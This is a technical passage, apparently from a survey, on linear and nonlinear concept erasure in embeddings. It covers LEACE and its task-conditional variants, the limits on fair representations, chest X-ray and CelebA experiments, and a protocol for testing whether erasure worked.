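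The second theorem keeps the population fixed and considers equalized odds, which requires equal rates of positive answers between groups among people with the same Y. If two tasks differ and at least one has unequal base rates between groups, no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and also guarantee that every classifier satisfies equalized odds on both. Suppose the tasks are to predict profession and whether someone has a degree. A perfect classifier for one is also a possible, if poor, classifier for the other, so each would have to satisfy equalized odds on the other's task. Lechner and colleagues show that this forces equal base rates in both.

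These theorems still allow demographic parity on a fixed population that the holder can sample. *FARE* (2022) provides certificates that bound the demographic parity gap of any classifier, for any number of users, as long as their data come from the same distribution. Extending the certificates to equalized odds requires labels for Y.

*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) bounds the loss of utility for some decision rules. In its governance model, a data producer cleans the data without access to Y, a data user makes decisions from the result, and a regulator oversees fairness. Suppose a decision rule is smooth, meaning that its probabilities of a "yes" on any two inputs differ by at most the distance between them. Applying the rule to cleaned data then raises its average error by at most the average distance between the original and cleaned inputs, which the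 producer can calculate without knowing the task. The error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once the average distance exceeds 1. The bound also does not cover rules with sharp thresholds.

McNamara and colleagues define the "cost of mistrust" as the additional loss compared with having a single trusted party who sees everything. It is zero if erasure gives the same representation only to people who would have received the same decision, but can be large otherwise. In their tests on census and criminal justice data, stronger erasure raised the error in predicting the target only slightly.

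### Why a useful embedding still reveals the concept

Global erasure hides C in the population as a whole. A proof by He and colleagues shows that when C and Y are associated, any informative score from a globally erased embedding must still reveal C among examples with the same Y.

In their main example, Y is whether a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and C is whether it shows a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Let π₁ be the share of patients with a tube who have a collapsed lung, π₀ the share among patients without a tube, and β = π₁ − π₀. Consider a score s computed from Z, and suppose that among patients with the same diagnosis its average does not depend on the tube. Call this average g₁ for collapsed lungs and g₀ for the rest. The average score is then g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀) for patients with a tube and g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀) for the others, so

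E[s | C = 1] − E[s | C = 0] = β(g₁ − g₀).

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero for every linear score. If β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the average score is the same for both diagnoses. Therefore, if a linear score's average differs between the diagnoses, it must also differ between patients with and without tubes in at least one diagnosis group.

For full independence, the same calculation applies to f(s) for every bounded function f. If s is independent of C both overall and among examples with the same Y, the average of f(s) is the same for Y = 1 and Y = 0. Since this holds for every f, s is independent of Y and useless for predicting it.

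The X-rays show how large the distortion can be. In this dataset, 88 percent of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of the others, so β is 0.77. Imagine a score that averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.88 for patients with tubes and 0.11 for those without. To equalize these averages while keeping the two diagnoses one unit apart in each group, an eraser has to lower the scores of all patients with tubes by 0.77:

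| Average score after erasure | No chest tube | Chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung | 0 | −0.77 |
| Collapsed lung | 1 | 0.23 |

Both groups now average 0.11. But a treated collapsed lung scores only slightly higher than a healthy lung without a tube, so a classifier will confuse them. And anyone who knows the diagnosis can use the score to guess whether there is a tube.

If C and Y are unrelated, the conflict disappears, but global erasure still allows such leaks. For example, if an eraser outputs Z = Y XOR C, someone who sees only Z cannot recover C, but someone who also knows Y can.

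### Conditional leakage and the imputation ceiling

Conditional leakage is what Z reveals about C among examples that share a value of Y. It excludes what Y itself reveals about C, which no change to the embedding can hide from someone who knows Y.

He and colleagues measure both with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5. The conditional AUROC compares only examples with the same Y. Guessing C from Y alone is imputation, and its best possible AUROC is the imputation ceiling:

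½ + |β|/2.

For the chest tubes, the ceiling is 0.886. If there is no conditional leakage, no attacker can exceed it, with or without access to Y. An attack that stays below the ceiling does not rule out conditional leakage, because it can still separate patients with the same diagnosis.

In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) had earlier called the information in Y "fundamental leakage" and asked whether a representation could reveal nothing more. It can if the input determines Y, because the holder can release Y itself. But if every input leaves some doubt about Y, then for any representation Z with more than γ bits of information about Y, there is some attribute that an attacker who sees both Z and Y can guess more than 2^γ times as accurately as from Y alone. The theorem covers every conceivable attribute, so it does not rule out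 hiding one chosen concept.

### Erasing within each value of the target

The covariance between the embedding and the concept has three parts. Let q be the share of examples with Y = 1, and let c₁ and c₀ be the covariances between X and C among examples with Y = 1 and Y = 0. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average embeddings of these two sets, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ the shares with C = 1. Then

Σ_XC = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

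The last term exists only because Y predicts C, and it points along μ₁ − μ₀, the difference that a linear classifier for Y uses. LEACE removes the direction of the whole sum, so if the last term is large, it removes much of the signal for Y. It can still leave parts of c₀ and c₁ that point in other directions.

TC-LEACE, short for task-conditional LEACE, removes the directions of c₀ and c₁ and allows the last term to remain. It applies the LEACE formula to two concept labels, one for each value of Y. Each label is C minus its average among examples with that value of Y, and zero for all other examples. The result is a single linear map that removes at most two directions. On the fitting data, it gives patients with and without tubes the same average embedding within each diagnosis. The covariance with the concept that remains is

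Cov(Z, C) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(Z, Y),

so TC-LEACE deliberately leaves C predictable to the extent that Y predicts it. Fairness researchers had already conditioned on Y, for example in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), but He and colleagues note that such methods shape the representation during training, whereas TC-LEACE works on finished embeddings.

### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

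He and colleagues tested this on CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, in which experts had marked collapsed lungs and tubes. Collapsed lungs appeared in 3,196 images and tubes in 1,423, including 1,253 with both. The embeddings came from RAD-DINO, a model trained on other chest X-rays. They fitted the erasers on one set of patients, trained attackers on a second and tested on a third. For each attack they tried logistic regression and a small neural network, and used the one that did better on validation data except where noted in the table.

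| AUROC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

TC-LEACE avoided 76 percent of the accuracy loss that LEACE caused for linear users, with almost the same conditional leakage. In exchange for the additional loss, LEACE protected against inferring the tube from the diagnosis, as shown by the lower AUROC for attackers who have only the embedding.

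As the theory predicts, most of LEACE's damage came from comparisons between a patient with a tube and one without, which accounted for 73 percent of the linear loss. In the original embeddings, treated collapsed lungs were easier than untreated ones to tell from images with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube (0.949 against 0.886), probably because the probe used the tube as a clue. After LEACE, the treated ones were much harder to detect than the untreated ones (0.614 against 0.808). TC-LEACE keeps some of this shortcut, but it also beat LEACE at detecting collapsed lungs among patients without tubes (0.854 against 0.808), so the shortcut is not its only advantage.

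Neither eraser stopped the neural network from finding tubes. Logistic regression found them slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, apparently because data were scarce. Only 170 patients' images in the whole set showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 of them. When the researchers fitted both erasers on the embeddings to be released, logistic regression scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. This comparison separates the leak expected from the proof from sampling error, and shows that the leak is small for linear attackers.

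Orthogonalization, a third method, subtracts a regression on the true concept label. It made matters worse, raising a neural network's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944. Most patients with tubes have collapsed lungs, so the average difference between patients with and without tubes is largely a difference in diagnosis. Subtracting that difference for every patient with a tube moves the embeddings of treated collapsed lungs away from those of untreated ones. Oracle LEACE makes the same subtraction when C is the only label, so it probably has the same defect.

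The evidence comes from one pair of variables in one hospital's data, and the researchers had explored the same data before fixing their hypotheses. With two other image models, TC-LEACE again avoided about three quarters of the linear loss, but its conditional AUROC was 0.023 to 0.025 higher than LEACE's. That difference was still within the 0.0785 margin the researchers had set from the attack's noise level.

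### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

He and colleagues used CelebA to vary the strength of the association. They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, and 85 had enough images. Values of |β| ranged from zero to 0.684, with the highest for smiling as Y and high cheekbones as C.

After LEACE, the conditional AUROC averaged between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the image model. LEACE left 91.5 to 97.3 percent of the original conditional leakage, mainly because a linear eraser barely hinders a neural network.

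The researchers predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce the linear probe's loss on comparisons between the two concept groups without raising conditional leakage by more than a small margin. Leakage stayed within that margin, but the reduction in loss was not statistically significant at the 0.05 level. Averaged over all pairs, the loss fell from 0.011–0.014 to about 0.004–0.007, with p-values between 0.056 and 0.109 after correction for twelve tests. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, TC-LEACE cut the loss by about two thirds. In the third with the weakest, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions and LEACE removes only one.

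Labels for Y therefore seem to matter mainly when Y and C are strongly associated. However, the comparison by thirds was only descriptive, and the study used facial attributes such as high cheekbones as stand-ins for sensitive ones. It also tested only binary variables and did not develop a nonlinear eraser that conditions on Y.

### Preserving the covariance with a known task

Another use of task labels is to keep the goal of global erasure but choose the output with Y in mind. SPLINCE, which Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduced in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, finds the smallest linear change with

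PΣ_XC = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY.

The first condition is linear guardedness. The second keeps the covariance between the embedding and Y unchanged. Both can hold only if the directions for C and Y do not coincide.

SPLINCE helps less than it seems to, because it discards the same directions as LEACE. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear model retrained without regularization therefore makes the same predictions from either output. In the earlier two-coordinate example, if Σ_XY points along (1, 1), SPLINCE produces (x₂, x₂), which again contains only x₂. On the chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 for retrained linear models. SPLINCE also cannot avoid the conflict with conditional leakage, because it is designed to keep the linear signal for Y.

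SPLINCE can make a difference when the user retrains with regularization or does not retrain at all. Holstege and colleagues erased gender from embeddings of biographies while keeping the embeddings' covariance with whether the person was a professor. They made gender and being a professor strongly correlated in the training data and uncorrelated in the test data. A regularized classifier was more accurate after SPLINCE than after LEACE or SAL.

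They also edited the last layer of Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, without retraining it. They wanted the model to stop relying on stereotypes, such as plumbers being men, but to keep factual gender, as in "waitress". In the original model, each one-unit increase on a scale of factual gender multiplied the odds of writing "he" rather than "she" by 15.7. Both methods greatly reduced the effect of stereotypes, but LEACE also weakened the factual signal, lowering the factor to 12.1, while SPLINCE strengthened it, raising the factor to 24.3.

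### The price of keeping a nearby direction

Exact preservation becomes costly when the direction to keep lies close to the direction to erase. Let u be the direction to keep and v the one to erase, both of length 1, with a cosine of r between them. In whitened coordinates, this cosine is the correlation between the best linear predictions of Y and C. Then

u = rv + √(1 − r²) w,

where w has length 1 and is at right angles to v. An eraser P with Pu = u and Pv = 0 must satisfy √(1 − r²) Pw = u, so it stretches w to a length of 1/√(1 − r²). Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that this is the least amplification that any linear map can achieve. It is about 2.3 for r = 0.9 and 7.1 for r = 0.99, and for r = 1 the two requirements are incompatible.

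Amplification doesn't destroy information, so a retrained linear model without regularization can compensate for it. But a classifier used without retraining receives all variation along w, including noise, at 2.3 times its original strength, and amplification also distorts the distances a search engine uses. Allowing some error in u reduces the amplification. Samanta and colleagues' bound implies that, at r = 0.9, an eraser that removes v completely without amplifying anything changes u by at least 56 percent of u's length.

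### Options when the task is unknown

A holder who knows only C cannot fit TC-LEACE or SPLINCE. They can reasonably accept the loss from global erasure if C is only weakly associated with the likely uses. In the weakly associated CelebA pairs, the loss for linear users was close to zero.

A holder who can list some plausible tasks and label a sample for each can estimate the loss beforehand. He and colleagues derive a formula for linear users that assumes normally distributed scores with equal spread. Suppose the original score separates the two values of Y by Δ standard deviations in both concept groups. After LEACE, its AUROC on comparisons between the groups becomes

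Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2) or Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a positive β, the first value applies when the example with Y = 1 has C = 1 and the other has C = 0, and the second value applies to the opposite case. Comparisons within a group stay the same. For an original AUROC of 0.90, with Y and C each split evenly, the formula gives these results:

| Association β | Estimated AUROC after LEACE |
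|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 |

On CelebA, such estimates differed from the measured loss on comparisons between groups by about 0.003 on average. For the chest X-rays, the formula predicted a loss of 0.146, and the measured loss was 0.128. The formula strongly overestimates the loss for neural networks, which can recover much of what LEACE hides from linear models.

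A more direct check is to run the eraser and retrain a probe on the erased embeddings. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* defines interference as the share of a probe's improvement over a constant guess that is lost after LEACE. If a probe lowers the loss by 0.40 relative to a constant guess with the original embeddings and by 0.30 with the erased ones, the interference is 25 percent. Neither check covers tasks that nobody anticipated.

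The holder could instead wait for each user to name a task and supply labels, then release a separate version fitted with TC-LEACE. But users could undo the erasure by pooling their versions. Each version discards at most two directions, and these usually differ between tasks. If no direction is missing from both versions, two users who pool their copies have a linear transformation of the complete original embedding, and the concept is as easy to predict as it was before erasure. The holder therefore needs contracts or access controls that prevent users from pooling versions.

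Another compromise is to erase only part of the concept. If LEACE's correction is halved, a retrained probe can still predict C as well as before, because the halved correction is an invertible linear map that the probe can undo. Partial erasure therefore has to add noise or stop a nonlinear eraser early. In the skewed samples of tweets, stopping Obliviator early preserved more accuracy on sentiment but left race easier to predict.

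### When global erasure is still the right aim

TC-LEACE treats whatever Y reveals about C as permitted. This is reasonable when a hospital has already agreed to share the diagnosis, but less reasonable when the concept is a person's religion and a guess can harm them however the recipient arrived at it. Stadler and colleagues warn that even fundamental leakage can reveal things people did not expect to disclose. If any inference of C from the embedding is unacceptable, the holder should erase globally and accept lower accuracy on associated tasks.

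When the task is unknown, there is also no approved Y whose information the holder could treat as permitted. A version of the embeddings that keeps the association between C and diagnosis exposes the concept to every recipient, including those who never needed the diagnosis. For linear erasure, the holder can use X and C alone to define a target, which is equal group averages in the whole population.

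Global erasure protects against people who have only Z. Someone who also knows Y may learn more about C by combining Y with Z than from Y alone. When C and Y are associated, only an embedding that contains no information about Y can prevent both this and any inference about C from Z alone.

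## How can one tell whether an erasure worked?

A data holder who has labels only for the concept C faces two problems. If one probe fails to predict C from the erased embeddings, another probe might still succeed. And without a target variable Y, the data holder has no task on which to measure how much useful information survived.

### Concepts that seemed to be gone

In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict race from the network's vectors. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was 49.0 percent accurate, about chance, so race seemed to have been erased. The researchers then froze the network and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same vectors. It was 56.0 percent accurate, and 59.7 percent accurate on a separate set of 166,000 unseen tweets. In three other combinations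 of task and attribute, new classifiers reached between 57.3 and 63.1 percent.

A likely reason is that the network can keep changing its vectors to make the adversary fail with its current weights, while a classifier trained afterwards gets fixed vectors. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out another explanation, that the network had removed the attributes only from its training tweets. New classifiers also recovered the attributes from those tweets, with accuracies of 58.1 to 64.3 percent. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the 56.0 percent to 54.8, but no setting removed an attribute completely.

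Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found a similar problem in the debiased word embeddings of Bolukbasi and colleagues. That method removes a gender direction, so a test based on the same direction necessarily finds no bias. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words most biased towards each gender in the original embeddings and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5 percent of the words, down from 99.9 percent before debiasing. A classifier with a Gaussian kernel, trained on 1,000 biased words, predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy.

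Removing one direction barely changes the similarity of most pairs of words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

Testing LEACE with a linear probe on the data used to fit it is also circular, as He and colleagues point out, because the probe always scores at chance on that data.

### Why a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret

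A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for gender and one for profession:

| Person | Embedding | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Female surgeon | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Male nurse | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |
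| Male surgeon | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The sign of the first coordinate gives gender without error. A classifier that uses only this coordinate has a margin (the distance from its boundary to the nearest point) of 1. Weighting both coordinates equally raises the margin to √2, so a classifier trained for the largest margin will also use profession, although this makes it no more accurate. Kumar and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the other features also separate the groups among the points nearest the boundary.

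INLP then projects out the slanted direction. Before the projection, a profession classifier that used only the second coordinate was right about everyone. Afterwards, that coordinate is zero for female nurses and male surgeons, so the classifier cannot classify them.

To test this on real data, the researchers trained classifiers on examples that all had the same concept value, so the classifiers could not depend on the concept. A good eraser should leave such a classifier's accuracy unchanged. In one test, the task was to detect whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation between the task and the concept except zero.

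Kumar and colleagues want to remove only the features that the concept causes and keep those merely correlated with it. Making C unpredictable from Z is a different aim, because it requires removing some correlated information too. LEACE would also avoid the mistake in the table, because with equal numbers of people in the four groups it would change only the first coordinate.

The result still matters for testing because it means that leakage can come from either the concept's own features or those that predict Y. If Y predicts C with 80 percent accuracy, a probe that detects only Y also scores 80 percent. Kumar and colleagues saw probe accuracy level off near this level after adversarial training, and whether the concept's own features had survived could not be determined from the score alone. In their experiments with skewed data, Elazar and Goldberg avoided this problem by training and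 testing the attacker on a balanced sample, in which sentiment did not predict race. Balancing requires labels for Y, as do the conditional audits described earlier.

### Choosing probes and baselines

Testing for leakage requires new probes, trained on embeddings not used to fit the eraser and scored on a third set. The type of probe also matters. When Simai and colleagues tried to predict race from the DIAL mention tweets, their nearest-neighbour classifier beat the baseline by 7.2 points and a Gaussian-kernel classifier beat it by 5.9. A four-layer network beat it by only 2.8, so testing with that network alone would have missed more than half of the leak.

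Simai and colleagues also train each network probe three times from different starting weights and report the highest accuracy. Choosing the run on validation data is safer, because the highest of several noisy test scores tends to exceed chance even when the embeddings retain no information about the concept.

Akbari and colleagues also check the probe's training accuracy. If a flexible network cannot fit the concept labels even on its own training data, the groups probably overlap. As Obliviator ran, the training accuracy of a network with five hidden layers fell almost to chance. The result depends on the network's size, because a large enough network can memorize any set of distinct embeddings, while a small one would fail to separate groups that alternate at very fine spacing.

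Another measure is description length, which Saillenfest and Lemberger report alongside accuracy. One way to compute it is to train a probe on a small block of labelled examples, count the bits needed to encode the labels of the next block (−log₂ p for each label to which the probe gave probability p), add that block to the training data, and repeat. If two embeddings allow the same final accuracy, the one from which a probe learns more slowly has the greater description length.

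Accuracy can hide a leak even when compared with the right baseline, which is the share of the most common class and not always 50 percent. Suppose 10 percent of people have some attribute, and Z marks 20 percent of the population. The attribute is present in 40 percent of the marked people and 2.5 percent of the rest. The best guess for everybody is still "no", which is right 90 percent of the time, so no probe can beat the baseline.

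Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each concept group, reveals the leak. A probe that answers "yes" for the marked people correctly classifies 80 percent of those with the attribute and 87 percent of those without it. Its balanced accuracy is 83 percent, compared with 50 percent for chance. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* rescales this measure to 2 · BalAcc − 1, so that chance is 0 and perfect prediction is 1. The probe scores 0.67 on this scale.

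Small test sets make accuracy estimates noisy. With 1,000 balanced examples, the standard error of an accuracy near chance is 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 52 percent is compatible with no leakage.

### Testing for dependence directly

A permutation test can check for dependence between Z and C without a trained probe. The tester computes a measure of dependence, such as HSIC, on held-out data, then recomputes it several hundred times, shuffling the concept labels among the examples each time. Shuffling breaks any link between Z and C, so the recomputed values show what to expect from chance. If fewer than about 5 percent of them are as large as the original value, the test rejects independence.

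Simai and colleagues ran this test with 500 shuffles on embeddings from their conditional autoencoder. For each sample size, they used 20 separate samples of tweets. The table shows how many of the 20 tests rejected independence.

| Embeddings | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, either task | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Erased, mention task | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Erased, sentiment task | 0 | 4 | 10 |

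If Z and C were independent, about one test in 20 would reject independence by chance. The erased embeddings therefore still depend on race, even on the sentiment task, where none of the additional probes beat the baseline by more than 1 point. The dependence is weak, since HSIC fell at least 67-fold. A test on only 1,000 tweets would not have detected it, so the sample should be as large as the one an attacker could collect.

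The test does not measure how accurately an attacker could predict C, and it can miss patterns that are too fine for its kernel. Simai and colleagues trained the eraser to minimize an approximation of HSIC, so a second test with a different kernel width would be useful.

### Overlap with the original neighbours

When there is no Y, the holder can compare the erased embeddings with the originals. The neighbour overlap that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measured on GloVe words has this formula:

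A_k = average of |N_k(x) ∩ N_k(z)| / k.

Here N_k(x) is the set of the k inputs closest to a given input in the original embeddings, and N_k(z) is the corresponding set in the erased embeddings. Unchanged embeddings score 1. Random vectors score about k/n for n inputs, which was about 0.50 there because k was half of n.

The overlap measure can catch damage that a probe misses. After one eraser, based on a mutual-information estimate called CLUB, was applied to GloVe word embeddings, a probe could still predict gender with 98.1 percent accuracy. But the overlap was 0.55, close to the random score of 0.50, and agreement with human ratings of word similarity had fallen from 0.70 to 0.06. The eraser had kept the two gender clusters but scrambled the words within them.

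A low overlap does not always mean that information is lost, however. Suppose four documents have one coordinate for their source and one for their topic:

| Document | Embedding | Nearest neighbour before | Nearest neighbour after erasing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill on immigration | (0, 0) | bill on health | tweet on immigration |
| Bill on health | (0, 1) | bill on immigration | tweet on health |
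| Tweet on immigration | (3, 0) | tweet on health | bill on immigration |
| Tweet on health | (3, 1) | tweet on immigration | bill on health |

Every nearest neighbour changes, so A₁ is 0, below the 1/3 expected from choosing neighbours at random. But the eraser keeps the topic perfectly, and searching by topic now works better. Computing neighbours separately within each source avoids this misleadingly low score and gives an overlap of 1 here.

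Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues note that a nonlinear eraser can bend the embedding space, which changes the embeddings' neighbours without destroying information. A retrained classifier may still perform well, but a search engine that relies on distances will not. Half of the collection is also far too large a neighbourhood for evaluating search, because users see only the top few results.

### Reconstruction and withheld attributes

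Another test is to train a new decoder to predict the original embedding X from Z and C, then measure its error on held-out data. A natural baseline is the error from predicting each embedding as the average of its concept group.

Raw reconstruction error is a poor guide to lost utility because it depends on the scale of the embeddings. The autoencoder of Simai and colleagues had a mean squared error of 0.0643 on Llama embeddings and 0.0014 on DeepSeek embeddings, a 46-fold difference. Yet retrained profession classifiers lost only 0.4 and 0.3 points of accuracy, respectively, on the reconstructed embeddings.

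A decoder that is given C can also reconstruct X perfectly when the information in Z is useless to someone who does not know C, as in the earlier XOR example. Training a second decoder without C reveals this problem. If U and C are each coded as +1 or −1, the total variance of X is 2. The second decoder has an error of 1 when Z = U, because it can recover U but not C. Its error is 2 when Z is the XOR output, the same as if Z were random.

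The holder can also check attributes that the eraser never used. Avitan and colleagues did this with their control attributes but acknowledge that such a test covers only the attributes on the list. Documents often come with suitable metadata, such as date, length or subject.

Without metadata, clusters can serve as labels. In a toxic-language experiment, Simai and colleagues clustered the sentence embeddings of prompts into 20 topics. Topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent by chance, so no edit could hide toxicity completely and keep the topics intact. Clusters mostly reflect prominent content, so this test is of little use for rare or subtle attributes.

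Withheld attributes can also reveal scrambling. If U is a withheld attribute and the eraser outputs U for women and the opposite of U for men, a probe for U trained only on women will be wrong about every man.

### Removing source and language from documents

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive test of an eraser on tasks it wasn't fitted for. When researchers pool documents from several sources, the embeddings often group by source or language instead of by subject. Fan and colleagues fitted LEACE to erase source or language from the embeddings of ten models with 23 to 560 million parameters. They used no topic or event labels to fit it.

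For clustering, they combined summaries of bills in the US Congress, newspaper articles and presidential executive orders, with 1,902 to 3,211 documents in each combination. An algorithm sorted the documents into 21 clusters, the same as the number of policy topics. Purity is the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their cluster.

In the search tests, each document had a counterpart about the same event in another source or language. The data included summaries of US Supreme Court cases, parallel summaries of Swiss court decisions, and news articles. Recall@1 is the share of documents for which the counterpart is the top result. The table shows selected results, including some of the largest and smallest gains.

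| Documents | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and newspapers | MiniLM | purity | 0.346 | 0.507 |
| Executive orders and newspapers | E5-small | purity | 0.289 | 0.290 |
| US cases, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | E5-small | recall@1 | 0.176 | 0.353 |
| News, English and other languages | E5-small | recall@1 | 0.318 | 0.554 |
| Swiss cases, German and Italian | E5-large | recall@1 | 0.175 | 0.826 |
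| Swiss cases, German and Italian | MiniLM | recall@1 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Swiss cases, French and Italian | Nomic-v2 | recall@1 | 0.968 | 0.979 |

Purity rose for every model and every combination of sources. Search improved most where the concept had dominated the distances between embeddings. In the German and French summaries, for example, the direction of greatest variance separated the two languages almost exactly. Across the search datasets, the share of variance along the direction of greatest variance correlated at 0.79 with the improvement in recall@1. Erasure could not add abilities that a model lacked, and MiniLM, which is not multilingual, still almost never found the Italian version of a German summary.

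To check whether erasure hurts performance on other tasks, Fan and colleagues applied two of the fitted erasers to 16 unrelated tasks from the MTEB benchmark, using two embedding models. No score fell by more than 0.009. This is reassuring for anyone who applies an eraser to new material, but it is an easy test. With two sources, LEACE removes only one direction out of hundreds, and there was no special reason to expect the unrelated tasks to depend on it. A harder test would use the same documents for a task correlated with their source.

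The benchmark did distinguish LEACE from a cruder method that removes the direction of greatest variance. The two did almost equally well on the Supreme Court summaries with the E5 models, but on the legal search tasks in MTEB, the cruder method reduced one score from 0.915 to 0.012. A drop that large is surprising when only one direction is removed, so it may partly reflect how the researchers applied the method.

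Erasure did not help everywhere. When Fan and colleagues erased the source from embeddings of English news articles, search did not improve, because dozens of outlets had only a handful of articles each. Huang and colleagues found mixed results in 2024 when they used LEACE to remove language information from search embeddings. Fan and colleagues suggest that matching short queries to documents may benefit less from erasure than matching documents to each other.

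The Swiss data were also favourable because parallel summaries have the same content in every language, so the concept was almost unrelated to the useful information. The erasure was meant to improve comparison rather than ensure secrecy, so the gains do not show that an attacker could no longer identify the source or language.

### Fairness and changed conditions

Some tests measure how erasure affects a later classifier's decisions. On the DIAL tweets, KRaM reduced the demographic parity gap in sentiment predictions from 0.26 to 0.08. Random vectors would reduce it to 0.01, so the gap also needs to be reported with accuracy. At a gap of about 0.03, Simai and colleagues' autoencoder reached 69 percent accuracy on sentiment, compared with 60 percent for task-blind Obliviator and 67 percent for the task-aware version.

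Erasure can also help when the training data contain a misleading correlation that is absent from the test data. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used images of digits whose background colour correlated strongly with the digit in the training set but not in the test set. Erasing colour raised test accuracy from 79.9 to 87.1 percent. They caution that erasure does not guarantee fairness, which depends on the application.

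### A test protocol for an unknown task

The following steps combine these tests for a holder who has X and C but no Y.

1. Divide the data by person into four parts: one to fit the eraser, one to train probes, one to choose settings and one for the final test. Data used for fitting make linear erasers look perfect, and a probe could recognize people who appear in more than one part.

2. Fix the baselines and the acceptable leakage in advance. Run the same probes on the original embeddings and on random vectors. If the probes cannot find C in the originals, their failure on Z means nothing, and the random vectors show what total loss looks like.

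3. Train new probes of several kinds on Z, including linear models, networks of different sizes, kernel classifiers and nearest neighbours. Report balanced accuracy or AUROC with its margin of error. Increase the number of labelled examples up to what an attacker might have, because leakage that is still rising at the largest size is probably an underestimate.

4. Run a permutation test on the largest available sample, with more than one kernel width. It can detect weak dependence that every probe missed.

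5. Fit the eraser again with shuffled concept labels and repeat the preservation tests below. Any damage that remains comes from the method itself and not from removing the concept.

6. Measure neighbour overlap within each concept group, both for the top ten neighbours and for larger sets. Then train decoders with and without C. The overlap shows whether distances survived, and the pair of decoders shows whether a user needs to know C to read the information.

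7. Test as many withheld attributes as possible, including rare ones and some that are strongly associated with C. Train some of the probes on one concept group and test them on another to detect scrambling. Use half of the attributes to choose the eraser's settings and keep the other half for the final test, since an attribute that has guided a choice no longer stands in for an unforeseen task.

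8. Try a few complete uses, such as a search, a clustering and a classifier whose decisions can be compared between groups. If some users will keep their old classifiers, include one trained on people who all share the same concept value, as Kumar and colleagues recommend. Its accuracy should not drop, because it had no way to learn to rely on the concept.
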